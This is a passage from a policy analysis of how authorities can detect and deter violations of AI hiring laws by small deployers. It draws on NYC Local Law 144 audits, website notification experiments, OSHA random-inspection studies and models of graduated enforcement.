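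Penalties range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so one violation that continued for a year could cost up to $547,500. The law does not specify whether a violation means one tool, one job advertisement or one applicant. If a firm could pay a $547,500 penalty and would spend $6,000 a year on compliance, a 1.1% annual chance of detection would make compliance cheaper than the expected penalty.

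Enforcement has relied on complaints. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), the head of DCWP at the time told the city council that her department was not expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources for the law when it passed, and took an "education-first approach". By June 2025, two years after enforcement began, it had not received a significant number of complaints. DCWP's website invites people to report employers that did not give the required notices, but applicants who received no notice will rarely know that the employer used a tool.

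### Null compliance

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), a study by Cornell University researchers, is the most thorough outside check of the law. The researchers trained 155 students to search employers' websites for audit reports and notices as job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The students checked 391 employers in October and November 2023, about four months after enforcement began. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%). Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, they found audit reports from 14 and notices from 12. Only 11 employers had published both.

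Wright and colleagues do not conclude from these numbers that violations were widespread. They coined the term "null compliance" for a situation in which an observer cannot tell whether an employer is violating the law or falls outside its scope. The searches cannot show how many of the 391 employers were using a covered tool. If only the 18 that published audit reports were using one, the compliance rate was 100%. If half the sample was, the rate was 9%, and if all 391 were, it was 5%.

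Wright and colleagues list seven reasons why a search might find nothing. The employer may not use a tool, may not know about the law, or may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool. It may still be looking for an auditor, or may have had an audit and withheld the results. It may send its notices by email or post, which the law allows, or may have put the documents where nobody can find them. Some of these explanations are lawful and others are violations, but an outside observer can't tell which one applies.

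The researchers also asked employers directly, with help from Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. Two supplied audit reports that the searches had missed, which suggests that even a motivated applicant would overlook some. Another said that it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs to comply with the law, and no outsider could have distinguished it from an employer that was hiding a tool.

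Employers were probably also selective about which audits they published. The published reports contained 386 impact ratios, and only nine were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8, and several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues could not prove that employers suppressed bad results, but employers had a clear incentive to do so, because a poor ratio on a public website could help a rejected applicant or a federal agency bring a discrimination case, which might cost far more than DCWP's fine. In Becker's formula, the duty to publish raises the compliance cost most for employers with the most biased tools, which are the ones an authority would most like to find.

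Most employers in the sample recruit Cornell graduates, mainly into professional jobs, so the study provides little evidence about small firms. The researchers found no audits from employment agencies, though they did not design the sample to cover agencies.

### What state auditors found

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, published report 2024-N-6 on how DCWP enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The auditors called the system "ineffective", and their evidence shows where detection failed.

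Many complaints would never have reached DCWP. The auditors called 311, the city's public information line, posing as people with a complaint about a hiring tool. According to DLA Piper, 75% of these calls did not reach DCWP. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that operators often sent callers to other agencies, and told one to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law. DCWP said that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but the small number of complaints lends this little support, since most of the auditors' own calls did not get through to the agency.

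DCWP carried out one review that did not depend on complaints, covering 32 companies that Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had already identified as having published bias audits. City staff found one problem. The state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, concerning the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the way the results were posted. City staff had not followed their own formal procedure or consulted the city's technology office, which had the expertise they lacked.

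All 32 companies the city reviewed had at least tried to comply. An employer that published a flawed audit could be reviewed, though the city would probably have missed the flaw. A firm that knew how this worked would have had good reason to publish nothing, because then it had no chance of being reviewed.

These figures allow a very rough estimate of p for the 20-person agency. Suppose it breaks the law and draws one telephone complaint every five years. If a quarter of calls reach DCWP, and a reviewer recognises one violation in 17, the chance of detection is 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.06, or about 0.3% a year. At that rate, the fine would have to be about $2 million to make a $6,000 compliance cost worth paying. The complaint rate is a guess, people can also complain online, and some of the 17 potential violations might not have held up. But even if p were several times higher, it would still be below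 the 4% needed to deter a firm with $150,000.

Sources disagree about whether DCWP could have investigated proactively. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives it no power to do so, while the state's auditors concluded that proactive enforcement was allowed but rarely used. Wright and colleagues may be describing the text of Local Law 144, and the auditors the department's general powers. The auditors' reading seems more plausible, because the commissioner can issue subpoenas, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), and DCWP itself blamed its reliance on complaints on a lack of resources.

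### What the city changed in 2026

DCWP accepted ten of the auditors' 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route and track complaints properly, consult the technology office, monitor whether employers renew their annual audits, and use interviews and demonstrations of tools in its investigations. It declined to study why complaints were so few, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to investigate fully the 17 potential violations the auditors had given it. The accepted changes should improve how the department handles the cases it receives, but they do less to help it find violations that nobody reports.

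The department has changed considerably since then. Samuel Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, took over in January 2026 under a new mayor, and Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) describes a clear move away from a conciliatory style. *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine* (2026) gives the department's budget as about $78.5 million and its staff as 409, out of 561 authorized positions. A new research and analytics division helped recover $131.5 million from the delivery company DoorDash and will now apply data analysis to wage enforcement, according to Law360's *NYC Data Chief On $131M DoorDash Wage Deal, New Division*.

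It is uncertain how much of this will reach hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported in October 2026 that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. WilmerHale counts algorithmic decision-making among the department's early priorities and advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use before the department contacts them. But the cases in Levine's May testimony concern delivery pay, work schedules, fees and debt, and the testimony does not mention Local Law 144. An analyst can search payroll data for lost wages, but no comparable record of a ranking tool exists outside the company using it and its supplier.

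### Scanning websites and writing to their operators

Software can check far more firms than students or inspectors can. Security researchers routinely scan the web for faults, and several have run field experiments to test whether website operators fix the faults they are told about.

The experiment closest to law enforcement is *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web* (2021), by Maass and colleagues. They scanned 1.3 million websites for a faulty setting in Google Analytics, a tool for counting visitors. About 12.7% of the sites had the fault, which exposed their operators to liability under European data protection law. The researchers then contacted the operators of several thousand affected sites and sent nothing to a control group. They randomly varied whether the message came by letter or email, who sent it, and whether it described the fault as a privacy problem or a legal one.

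Overall, 56.6% of the contacted operators fixed the fault, against 9.2% of the control group. Letters from a legal research group that presented the fault as a compliance problem did best, with 76.3% of recipients fixing it. For emails from computer scientists that presented it as a privacy problem, the figure was 33.9%. No message came from a regulator or imposed a penalty. These results fit the view that many violations come from ignorance rather than calculation, because operators who had weighed the fine against the cost of compliance would have had little reason to change their minds.

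Earlier experiments on security faults had weaker results. In *The Matter of Heartbleed* (2014), Durumeric and colleagues emailed the operators of networks affected by a serious flaw in widely used encryption software. Of those contacted, 39.5% fixed it, compared with 26.8% of a control group. In *Hey, You Have a Problem* (2016), Stock and colleagues sent 35,832 reports about vulnerable websites, but only 5.8% reached anyone responsible. When an owner read the report, the chance of a repair was about 40%. After a month, 74.5% of the sites were still vulnerable. Much of the difficulty was therefore in reaching the right person, which may help explain why a posted letter from a credible sender worked so well in Maass and colleagues' German study.

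Letters are much cheaper than inspections. At €2 each, 10,000 letters would cost as much as ten inspections at €2,000 each. But the German result probably overstates what letters could achieve for AI law. Operators could correct the Google Analytics setting with a small change to their website, and Maass and colleagues gave them an online tool to check their work. Human oversight of a hiring tool, by contrast, takes staff time every week.

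A page's code showed the scanner both that the site used Google Analytics and that the setting was wrong. AI regulators mostly lack such evidence. Some hiring tools do leave partial traces. For example, an agency's "apply" button may lead to a page run by a supplier that sells ranking software. A scanner could use such links to list likely deployers, but it could not detect whether the agency had switched the ranking on.

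### Which duties an outsider can check

Duties to tell the public something are the easiest to check remotely, and duties about what happens inside the firm are the hardest.

| Duty | What an outsider can check | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that a firm uses AI in decisions (Colorado, New York City) | Whether a notice appears on the website or during an application | Whether a firm without a notice uses AI |
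| Published bias audit (New York City) | Whether it exists, is recent and contains the required figures | Whether the underlying data are sound, and whether a firm without an audit needs one |
| Disclosure that a chatbot is AI (in the EU, a duty on its developer) | Whether the chatbot discloses it in a test conversation | Whether an undisclosed correspondent is a person or a machine |
| Labels on deepfakes (EU) | Whether a label is present | Whether an unlabelled image or video is AI-made |
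| Explanation after a rejection (Colorado) | Whether a test applicant receives one within 30 days | Whether it is accurate, and whether a tool was involved if none arrives |
| Human oversight (EU) | Almost nothing | Whether the overseer is trained, reads the applications and ever overrules the tool |
| Logs and compliance records (EU, Colorado) | Nothing | Whether they exist and are complete |

An authority can check the last two duties in the table only by asking the firm for documents, interviewing its staff or watching the tool in use. Logs can show that a consultant approved 200 rankings in four minutes, too fast to have thought about each one, but even a slower pace would not prove that anyone had.

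Null compliance affects most duties that look easy to check. A scan of 10,000 recruitment websites might find 9,500 without an AI notice, and the authority would not know which of them should have one. It could write to the firms behind all 9,500 and require each to state whether it uses AI to rank applicants. Some would answer falsely, but a false answer is easier to prove than inadequate oversight, because the authority only has to show that the firm used the tool. The firm could also be fined separately under the AI Act for misleading the authority.

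## What inspections achieve and which firms to inspect

An authority that has a list of deployers must still decide how many to inspect and which ones. Both decisions depend on how much an inspection changes the behavior of the inspected firm and of other firms that hear about it. Most inspection records are a poor way to measure this effect because inspectors tend to visit firms where something has just gone wrong. A factory that has had an unusually bad year will usually have a better one next, even without an inspection, so a before-and-after comparison can attribute to the inspection an improvement that would have happened anyway. Two American safety agencies happened to avoid this problem by choosing some of their inspections at random.

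### Random inspections in California

Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, inspected randomly chosen firms in dangerous industries. Levine, Toffel and Johnson compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen (*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, 2012). Injuries fell by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others. The 95% confidence interval for the fall in injuries is wide, from about 2% to 18%.

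David Levine, an economist at Berkeley, testified to Congress that 4.4% of the inspected firms had closed by 2006, compared with 5.6% of the comparison firms, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Levine (2012) also reported no significant effect on jobs, payroll or sales, and some evidence that injuries stayed lower for at least five years, the longest period the study covered. All the firms had a single site and at least ten employees, with an average of 34, so they are the closest match in this research to the 20-person recruitment agency.

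The researchers counted injuries from workers' compensation claims rather than from the logs employers keep for inspectors, because an inspection often leads a firm to keep fuller logs. Very large factories reported more than twice as many injuries in the late 1980s after the federal safety agency fined a few of them millions of dollars for poor record-keeping. AI authorities could face the same distortion if they judged inspections by the problems deployers record afterwards, since the firms that had improved most might appear to be the worst.

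The researchers in the California study did not have the list from which Cal/OSHA randomly chose firms to inspect, so they built a comparison group by matching firms on industry, region and size. The comparison was therefore not fully randomized, which is why the US Department of Labor's review of the study rates its causal evidence as moderate.

Levine estimated very roughly that one inspection saved society $230,000 in medical costs and lost earnings over five years. This assumes that all injury costs fell by 26%, as compensation costs did. If they fell only as much as the number of injuries did, the saving would be about $86,000. An inspection in the federal programme cost about $3,400 on average, far less than either estimate.

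### The federal lottery of 2001 to 2010

The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) used something closer to a true lottery to choose inspection sites. Each year it surveyed between 60,000 and 80,000 workplaces in hazardous industries and listed the roughly 10,500 with the highest injury rates. If a local office could not inspect every site on its list, it entered the number it could inspect into software that picked that many at random.

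Arnold Ventures, a foundation that funded research on the programme, summarises the results for 13,251 workplaces. During the inspection year and the next three, sites that the software selected had 3% fewer injuries serious enough to keep a worker off work. Only about 80% of the selected sites were inspected, so the effect on inspected sites was about 4%, or 0.8 fewer injuries per inspection. If inspections did nothing, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 7% of the time (p = 0.07), just above the usual 5% threshold. The researchers had published their plan of analysis in advance, so they could not choose the most flattering calculation afterwards.

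The same researchers later reported a much larger effect in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), with each inspection leading to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over five years, a fall of 9%.

Most of the difference comes from visits to the sites that lost the lottery. OSHA got round to many of them in later years, which made the two groups more alike and hid part of the benefit. A rough correction is

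effect of a visit ≈ (difference in injuries between the groups) ÷ (difference in the share visited)

The 4% estimate divides 3% by 0.8, which assumes that inspectors never visited any unselected sites. The online appendix by Johnson and colleagues shows that four years after selection, inspectors had visited 78% of the selected sites and 28% of the others. Only 18% of the selected sites had received a visit by the end of the first calendar year. Averaged over the five years, the gap between the groups was about 50 percentage points. The effect of selection in the appendix is 3.5%, and dividing this by 0.5 gives 7%. The fuller statistical model in the published paper gives 9%.

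The method behind the 4% figure makes it too low, as Arnold Ventures acknowledges. The 9% figure corrects a real problem but depends more on the model. A visit seems to prevent between 4% and 9% of serious injuries at a dangerous workplace.

Workplace inspections probably improve compliance more than they reduce injuries, since many accidents have causes that no rule covers. An earlier study, which Johnson (2017) uses as a benchmark in *Regulation by Shaming*, found 28% to 48% fewer violations at later inspections of the same site. An AI authority's visits could likewise persuade many agencies to send the required explanations but do little to reduce unfair rejections.

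Larger estimates of the effect on injuries come mainly from studies without random assignment. *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections on occupational health* (Schubert, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues, 2026) pooled 12 studies and found a 25% lower risk of injury at inspected workplaces. The two most recent studies, one of which is the federal lottery, together showed an 11% lower risk. Results varied so much across studies that the pooled figure is a poor guide to the effect of any particular programme.

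### Visits with and without penalties

The effect of an inspection seems to depend on whether it ends with a fine, an order to correct something, or no action. *A systematic literature review of the effectiveness of occupational health and safety regulatory enforcement* (Tompa, Kalcevich and colleagues, 2016) found strong evidence that inspections with penalties reduce injuries, and weaker evidence that inspections without penalties have no effect.

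Haviland and colleagues (2012) studied small and medium-sized firms. They linked inspection results to compensation records for single-site manufacturers in Pennsylvania from 1998 to 2005. Inspections that led to a penalty reduced lost-time injuries by an average of 19% to 24% a year over the next two years. They found no such effect for inspections without penalties, or at workplaces with fewer than 20 or more than 250 employees.

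The fine itself may not have caused the improvement. Inspectors fine firms where they find violations, and those firms have the most to put right. Firms that already comply have little to improve, so they lower the average improvement for visits without penalties. Schubert and colleagues report that high penalties had an effect where low ones did not, but they also warn that some authorities issue orders and fines only to firms that ignored an earlier letter. Still, the link between penalties and improvement is a concern for Colorado, where the cure period will spare most first offenders a penalty until 2030.

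Larger fines can also harm the firms that pay them. Watson's *Heterogeneous Effects of Regulatory Enforcement* (2025) compared workplaces that OSHA fined after surprise inspections with similar ones that it inspected but did not fine. Workplaces fined less than $100 per worker later had about 5% more employment than the unfined ones and half the risk of closure. Those fined more than that had about 1% less employment and a 70% higher risk of closure.

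Watson attributes the first result to managers sometimes overlooking safety measures that would pay for themselves, which an inspector then makes them take. High fines tend to be for hazards that are expensive to fix, so the cost of compliance, rather than the fine, may explain some of the closures. Watson's dividing line of $100 per worker would be a $2,000 fine for the 20-person agency. Its maximum EU fine of €60,000 would be €3,000 per worker, roughly 30 times as much.

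### The smallest firms

Much less is known about firms with fewer than 20 employees. The California study left out firms with fewer than ten. The federal survey covered only workplaces with at least 40 employees until 2009, and at least 20 after that. One American study in the review by Schubert and colleagues found that repeat violations became more frequent after inspections at firms with up to 20 employees and less frequent at firms with 250 or more. One possible explanation is that a small firm without a safety specialist fixes the fault the inspector points out but later lets it recur.

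However, Gray and Shadbegian (2005), in *When and Why Do Plants Comply?*, found that paper mills owned by larger firms responded less to inspections and more to other enforcement actions. Even a small paper company is large compared with a recruitment agency, so this result may apply more to medium-sized firms than to small deployers.

Effects on injuries are hard to detect at very small workplaces, so a study that finds none there is only weak evidence that none exist. In the years of the lottery, American private employers averaged 2.3 injuries per 100 workers a year, counting only those that led to time off, restricted work or a transfer. At that rate, a firm of ten would have one about every four years, and researchers would need thousands of such firms to detect a 9% change. Small employers are also less likely to report the injuries they do have.

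Law and politics also keep inspectors away from small firms. OSHA's *Field Operations Manual* notes that Congress funds the agency on terms that restrict enforcement against small businesses in low-hazard industries. A firm whose consultants work at desks would be in the kind of industry that safety inspectors know least about.

### Effects on firms that receive no visit

The federal lottery also allowed two tests of general deterrence, and both found little of it between firms.

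In *Organizational and Geographic Spillover Effects of Regulatory Inspections* (2017), Johnson, Levine and Toffel studied how OSHA's inspections of randomly selected sites affected injuries at other sites. An inspection reduced the rate of serious injuries at the same company's other sites by 2.2% over the next four years, and by 7.7% at those in the same region. Injuries also fell slightly at neighbouring firms, including those in the same detailed industry and postcode, but by too little to distinguish from chance. A firm with one office has no sister sites, so the only effect the researchers could detect does not help with most small deployers.

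In the other test, reported in their appendix, Johnson and colleagues examined whether the threat of an inspection reduced injuries. A site whose injury rate put it just above the cut-off for OSHA's list was about 31 percentage points more likely to be inspected than a site just below. Among sites that OSHA never inspected, those just above the cut-off later had no fewer injuries than those just below. However, OSHA did not tell sites they were on the list until an inspector arrived unannounced, and the cut-off usually changed from year to year. Managers could hardly have reacted to a risk they had no way of knowing about, so the test does not rule out that they would respond if an authority advertised the risk.

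Publicity appears to make a large difference. In 2009, OSHA standardised a rule that its regional offices send a press release to local newspapers and trade publications whenever the penalties from an inspection reached $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. The agency did not announce the rule, so a firm with a $41,000 penalty was probably much like one with a $39,000 penalty, except that OSHA publicised its penalty. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) used this cut-off to compare what happened near firms just above and just below it.

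Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that an OSHA press release led to 73% fewer violations at other workplaces in the same sector within about five kilometres. It estimates that OSHA would need 210 additional inspections to achieve the same improvement. The paper's 2017 draft estimated 40 or more, so the number depends heavily on the method. Even at the lower figure, a press release would cost far less than the equivalent inspections.

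Johnson found the effect only where labour unions were strong, probably because workers who read about a neighbouring firm's violations could press their own employer for safer conditions, and managers acted to avoid this. This is less encouraging for AI law, because rejected applicants do not work for the firm that turned them down, usually do not know each other, and have no union to bargain for them.

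A fine can also deter other firms by strengthening the regulator's reputation for punishing violations. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance*, studied 217 large American pulp and paper mills from 1988 to 1996. In the year after a regulator fined one mill for water pollution, the violation rate across the state fell by about two-thirds. Other mills responded almost as strongly as the fined mill. Formal orders and notices without a fine had no detectable effect, and an additional inspection had much less effect than an additional fine.

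Conditions at these mills were close to ideal for deterrence. Every mill had to report its emissions each month, inspectors came about once a year on average, and false reports could lead to prison. The authorities therefore learned of most violations, though they rarely punished them. Managers did not know whether the regulator would act, and one fine showed them that it would. With AI deployers, the authority does not know about the violation in the first place. A fine against one recruitment agency would show the others that the authority is willing to punish, but it would do little to convince them that it could catch them.

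### Whether news of a fine reaches small deployers

Each regulator had fewer than ten paper mills on average, and mill managers could easily follow what happened to their competitors. The press releases Johnson studied went to local and trade media, and the improvement came from nearby firms in the same line of business. Both studies therefore measure deterrence among firms that were well placed to hear the news, and neither tests whether deterrence reaches firms that are not.

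A recruitment agency probably has some connections of this kind, such as a trade association, an industry newsletter or a software supplier that writes to its customers. A furniture shop that uses the same tool to hire two people a year may have none. Its owner reads about furniture and would not think a fine for a recruitment agency was relevant to the shop. Few of the firms that a statute classes as "AI deployers" would think of themselves that way.

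Inspections in the federal lottery had no measurable effect on neighbouring firms, which suggests that news of an ordinary inspection does not spread far on its own. The authority would have to spread it, for example by sending every firm in the same trade a short account of each fine, with the facts that made the conduct illegal. This looks worthwhile because, in the German experiment with letters to website operators, more than half of the operators fixed a fault after a message that mentioned no fine. Nobody appears to have tested whether adding news of a real fine would raise that share among small firms.

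### Random visits against visits that officials choose

If regulators can visit only a few firms, the choice of firms matters a great deal. The clearest test comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories often exceeded strict pollution limits and the regulator had too few inspectors to enforce them. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a trial of 960 industrial plants with the state's pollution control board.

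According to J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomised trials, 481 of the plants went into a group that received extra inspections and 479 into a comparison group. Each plant in the first group got at least one visit in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter, which averages about three visits a year. The regulator could not choose which plants got the additional visits.

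The number of inspections more than doubled, but compliance rose only slightly. Duflo and colleagues attribute this mainly to poor targeting. Inspectors found fewer extreme polluters on random visits than on visits the regulator chose. When officials chose which plants to visit, they visited half of them less than once a year and the ones they expected to be dirtiest up to ten times a year. Using a model of the regulator's choices, the researchers estimated that the visits officials chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits would have.

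The trial directly measured the slight rise in compliance, but the threefold difference comes from a simulation and depends on the model's assumptions. The officials also had prior information, since a dirty plant may have a history of bad readings or visible smoke that they could remember from the last visit. Even so, Duflo and colleagues judged the regulator's information to be poor and found that better monitoring would have reduced emissions further. An AI authority in its first year would know far less, and its officials' guesses about which agencies misuse a ranking tool might be little better than chance.

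### Choosing workplaces by prediction

Johnson, Levine and Toffel used OSHA's lottery to test whether software can choose workplaces to inspect better than a simple rule. The agency's rule was to list the workplaces with the highest injury rates two years earlier. The researchers trained machine-learning models on half of the workplaces in the lottery and tested them on the other half, repeating this with 250 different splits. One model predicted how many injuries a workplace would have without an inspection, and another predicted how many injuries an inspection would prevent.

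The three researchers found that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries with the same number of inspections by choosing the workplaces where an inspection would prevent the most. Choosing those where the models predicted the most injuries would have done nearly as well. Either approach would have been worth up to $850 million over the decade. In The Regulatory Review's *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, they put the gain at up to 16,000 fewer injured workers. The gains were similar when the models used only data that OSHA would have had at the time.

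As a formula, the benefit of a visit is the number of people the firm's AI affects, times the chance that the firm is breaking the law, times the chance that a visit would correct this. The table applies the formula to three deployers, using invented numbers.

| | Lone recruiter | 20-person agency | Large employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants per year | 200 | 2,000 | 100,000 |
| Chance of a violation | 60% | 40% | 10% |
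| Chance that a visit corrects it | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Applicants who benefit per visit | 60 | 400 | 5,000 |

The large employer comes first although it is the least likely to be breaking the law. An authority that ranked firms this way would visit every large employer before any agency and would never reach the lone recruiter, whose chance of detection and expected penalty would therefore fall to zero. If there are enough lone recruiters, they could together reject more people unlawfully than the large employers do. Johnson and colleagues could reasonably ignore this loss of deterrence because they found that OSHA's uninspected sites did not react to the threat of a visit. An AI authority that published its ranking could not assume that firms would be equally unresponsive.

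### Why some visits should stay random

Random inspections did poorly in Gujarat and would have prevented fewer injuries than targeted ones in the United States. But they made the better targeting possible, because the models required data on similar workplaces that differed only in whether the lottery had selected them to predict how much an inspection achieves.

An authority that learns only from the places it already visits can also overlook worse offenders elsewhere. Suppose most early complaints concern recruitment agencies, so inspectors visit agencies and find violations there. A model trained on those results will recommend visiting more agencies. Letting agents who screen tenants with AI never appear in the data, so the model cannot identify them as a higher risk even if they break the law more often. If 30% of the letting agents who use AI were breaking the law, 20 random visits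 among them would almost certainly uncover at least one violation, and would find six on average. Measuring the rate precisely would take a larger sample, but 20 visits would be enough to correct a badly mistaken assumption.

Records of past harm can mislead in a similar way. A researcher writing for the Center for Progressive Reform found that targeting by injury rate alone sent OSHA to many firms that were fully compliant and missed dangerous ones that had reported inaccurately or had not yet had a serious accident. OSHA partly guarded against this by adding to its lists each year some workplaces that had not answered its survey or had reported suspiciously few injuries. An AI authority could do the same with firms that ignore a letter asking whether they use AI.

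Random visits also give every firm, however small or obscure, some chance of inspection. The authority can afford them only if it draws from firms it knows or suspects to be deployers. The law may also limit random selection. In the water-pollution programme that Shimshack and Ward studied, the rules prohibited purely random inspections and required federal inspectors to choose plants on neutral grounds, such as location and the time since the last visit.

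### How many inspections American safety agencies manage

Federal workplace safety inspectors are few, and their number is falling. OSHA had 846 inspectors in February 2024 and 736 in June 2025, according to Labor Department inspector general figures cited in Bloomberg Law's *Worker Safety Agency Lost Scores of Inspectors Under Trump 2.0* (2026). According to Mining Connection's coverage of the inspector general's report, OSHA and its state partners expected to have about 1,720 inspectors in 2026 for 144 million workers, or one for every 84,000.

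Together they inspect fewer than 1% of workplaces a year. In 2016 they made 75,000 inspections among some 8 million workplaces, so at that rate the average site would be inspected less than once a century. About half of the federal inspections respond to events such as complaints, which leaves an even smaller share that an agency can allocate by lottery or prediction. Bloomberg Law's *Safety Agencies Show No Signs of Relaxing Enforcement for 2026* (2025) reports that OSHA carried out 17,170 planned inspections in the 2024 budget year.

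OSHA inspections have since fallen, though sources differ on how far. Bloomberg Law's *Warren Probes Work Safety Agency Over Enforcement Decline* (2026) cites data given to Senator Elizabeth Warren that showed 20% fewer inspections from April to September 2025 than a year earlier. FastDOL (2026), a company that analyses enforcement data, puts the federal fall at 13.5% and finds that state-run agencies made 5.3% more inspections over the same period. It also finds that the proactive share of federal inspections dropped from 45.1% before October 2025 to 39.6% afterwards. An agency short of staff still has to respond to complaints and accidents, so planned visits are easier to cut.

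Schubert and colleagues report that inspections by Germany's state labour inspectorates also fell, from 624,014 in 1991 to 133,564 in 2023, while the number of inspectors fell by over a third. Those inspectors have taken on other duties as well, such as checking emissions and product safety. If national authorities add AI to the work of existing inspectors, AI checks could similarly compete with other duties for the inspectors' time.

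The administration's 2026 budget plan had OSHA making 24,929 inspections, as Mehta notes. With 736 inspectors, that is about 34 each. Colorado has budgeted 0.4 of a post for its AI law. If AI inspections took as long as OSHA's, that would allow about 14 a year if the employee did nothing else. Requests for records could be much quicker than factory visits, but a dispute over whether a tool materially influenced a decision could take much longer.

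### Inspecting without injury records

An inspection can change what a firm does without driving it out of business, and this is the finding that applies most easily to AI. The findings on targeting are harder to apply because they depend on regular injury data, and no authority receives a comparable count of people whom an AI tool has wrongly rejected. American employers must log every serious injury, and OSHA surveyed tens of thousands of them each year, checked a random sample of the answers and fined firms for false ones. With these records, the model could account for about 70% of the variation in injuries between workplaces.

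Selection rates are the closest equivalent to injury rates. An employer could report what share of men and women, or of older and younger applicants, its tool advances, much as New York City's bias audits require. But selection rates can differ between groups for lawful reasons, whereas an injury is always a harm. The figures would also be noisy for small firms. If a tool advanced 10% of one group and 7% of another, the same gap as in the earlier example of fictitious applications, an agency with 2,000 applicants a year would need more than a year of data to tell bias from chance.

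Until better records exist, an authority would have to choose firms using cruder signs, such as how many and what kinds of decisions a firm makes with AI, complaints about the firm, and whether it answers letters. The authority could test these signs by recording what inspectors find at firms with and without each one. If it also chose some firms by lottery from the start, it could later compare visited and unvisited firms, as researchers did with OSHA's records. In the 2012 testimony, Levine urged Congress to build this kind of evaluation into major programmes, and said that rigorous evidence on OSHA was still scarce 40 years after its founding.

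Such a test would be large for a small authority. Suppose that 40% of deployers break a rule and that a visit reduces this by 30%, to 28%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the authority would need about 240 visited firms and 240 unvisited ones, and would have to inspect all 480 afterwards to see which complied. Including the 240 initial visits, that is 720 inspections, or about 21 years of work for one inspector at OSHA's pace. If a visit nearly halved the violation rate, as the highest estimate for OSHA implies, about 90 firms in each group would be enough. The 27 EU countries will enforce the same duties on deployers, so their authorities could reach these numbers by running a joint lottery and pooling the results.

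## Raising scrutiny and sanctions step by step

An authority that can inspect only a few firms can treat a firm leniently the first time, then watch it more closely and punish it more heavily if it keeps breaking the law. Many regulators practise some form of this approach, called graduated escalation. It is an appealing way to regulate small deployers because the prospect of harsher treatment later might deter firms that an affordable fine would not.

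### The enforcement pyramid

The best-known model of step-by-step enforcement is the pyramid in *The Benign Big Gun*, a chapter of Ayres and Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992). At the wide base, officials try to persuade a firm to comply. If that fails, they send a warning letter, then impose a civil fine, then prosecute, then suspend the firm's licence, and finally revoke it. Each layer is narrower than the one below because fewer firms should need it. A firm that starts to cooperate moves back down.

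The idea builds on a strategy from game theory called tit for tat, in which a player cooperates until the other side cheats, retaliates at once, and forgives as soon as the other side cooperates again. The political scientist John Scholz had already argued that regulators should play tit for tat even against firms that care only about profit. Ayres and Braithwaite add that few managers care only about profit. Braithwaite's interviews in coal mines, drug companies and nursing homes suggested that the same person can want both to make money and to obey the law. Starting with punishment destroys such a manager's goodwill, while a regulator that only persuades invites the manager to take advantage.

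On this view, the pyramid needs many steps as well as a severe sanction at the top. An agency whose only real power is to take a television station off the air will hardly ever use it, and the station knows that. Ayres and Braithwaite expect that with a severe final sanction, most cases will be settled cooperatively at the base of the pyramid, but their evidence for this is thin. A study of 96 Australian regulators found a group that had enormous powers and almost never used them, but it could not measure whether the firms they regulated complied more.

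AI laws give authorities few ways to escalate against small deployers. The 20-person recruitment agency doesn't need a licence to use its ranking tool, so authorities have no licence to suspend. In the EU, the main steps are a warning, then a fine of at most €60,000. In Colorado, they are a notice giving the deployer 60 days to correct the violation, then civil penalties.

Baldwin and Black (2008), in *Really Responsive Regulation*, raise several objections to step-by-step escalation, drawing partly on 50 interviews at Britain's environment department. A regulator can escalate only if it meets the same firm repeatedly, and in some industries it does not. If an authority inspects 1% of deployers at random each year, the chance that it visits a particular deployer twice within ten years is about 0.4%. Courts also often impose fines too low to worry small, mobile operators with little reputation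 to lose. Some risks are also too serious for the regulator to start with mild measures. If a clinic's AI tool is sending home patients who need urgent treatment, the authority should stop its use at once.

Baldwin and Black also report the legal scholar Karen Yeung's objection that the pyramid can be unfair, because it matches the sanction to a firm's attitude rather than to the harm it has done. An agency that unlawfully rejected thousands of people and then apologised could receive a lighter sanction than one that argued over a single missing notice.

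### Harrington's two groups

American firms in the 1970s and 1980s seemed to comply with pollution rules most of the time, even though penalties were rare and small. *Implementing Environmental Regulation* (Heyes, 2000) reports that Connecticut issued about 800 notices of violation in an average year but imposed penalties in only 21 cases, and those penalties averaged $221. In 1988, the economist Winston Harrington showed that escalation could explain why firms still complied.

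In Harrington's model, the authority sorts firms into two groups. It inspects firms in group 1 with a low probability, p1, and firms in group 2 with a higher probability, p2. When it catches a group 1 firm violating, it charges a small fine, F1, or none, and moves the firm to group 2. A group 2 firm caught violating pays a larger fine, F2, and stays in group 2. When the authority inspects a group 2 firm and finds it complying, it returns the firm to group 1 with probability u.

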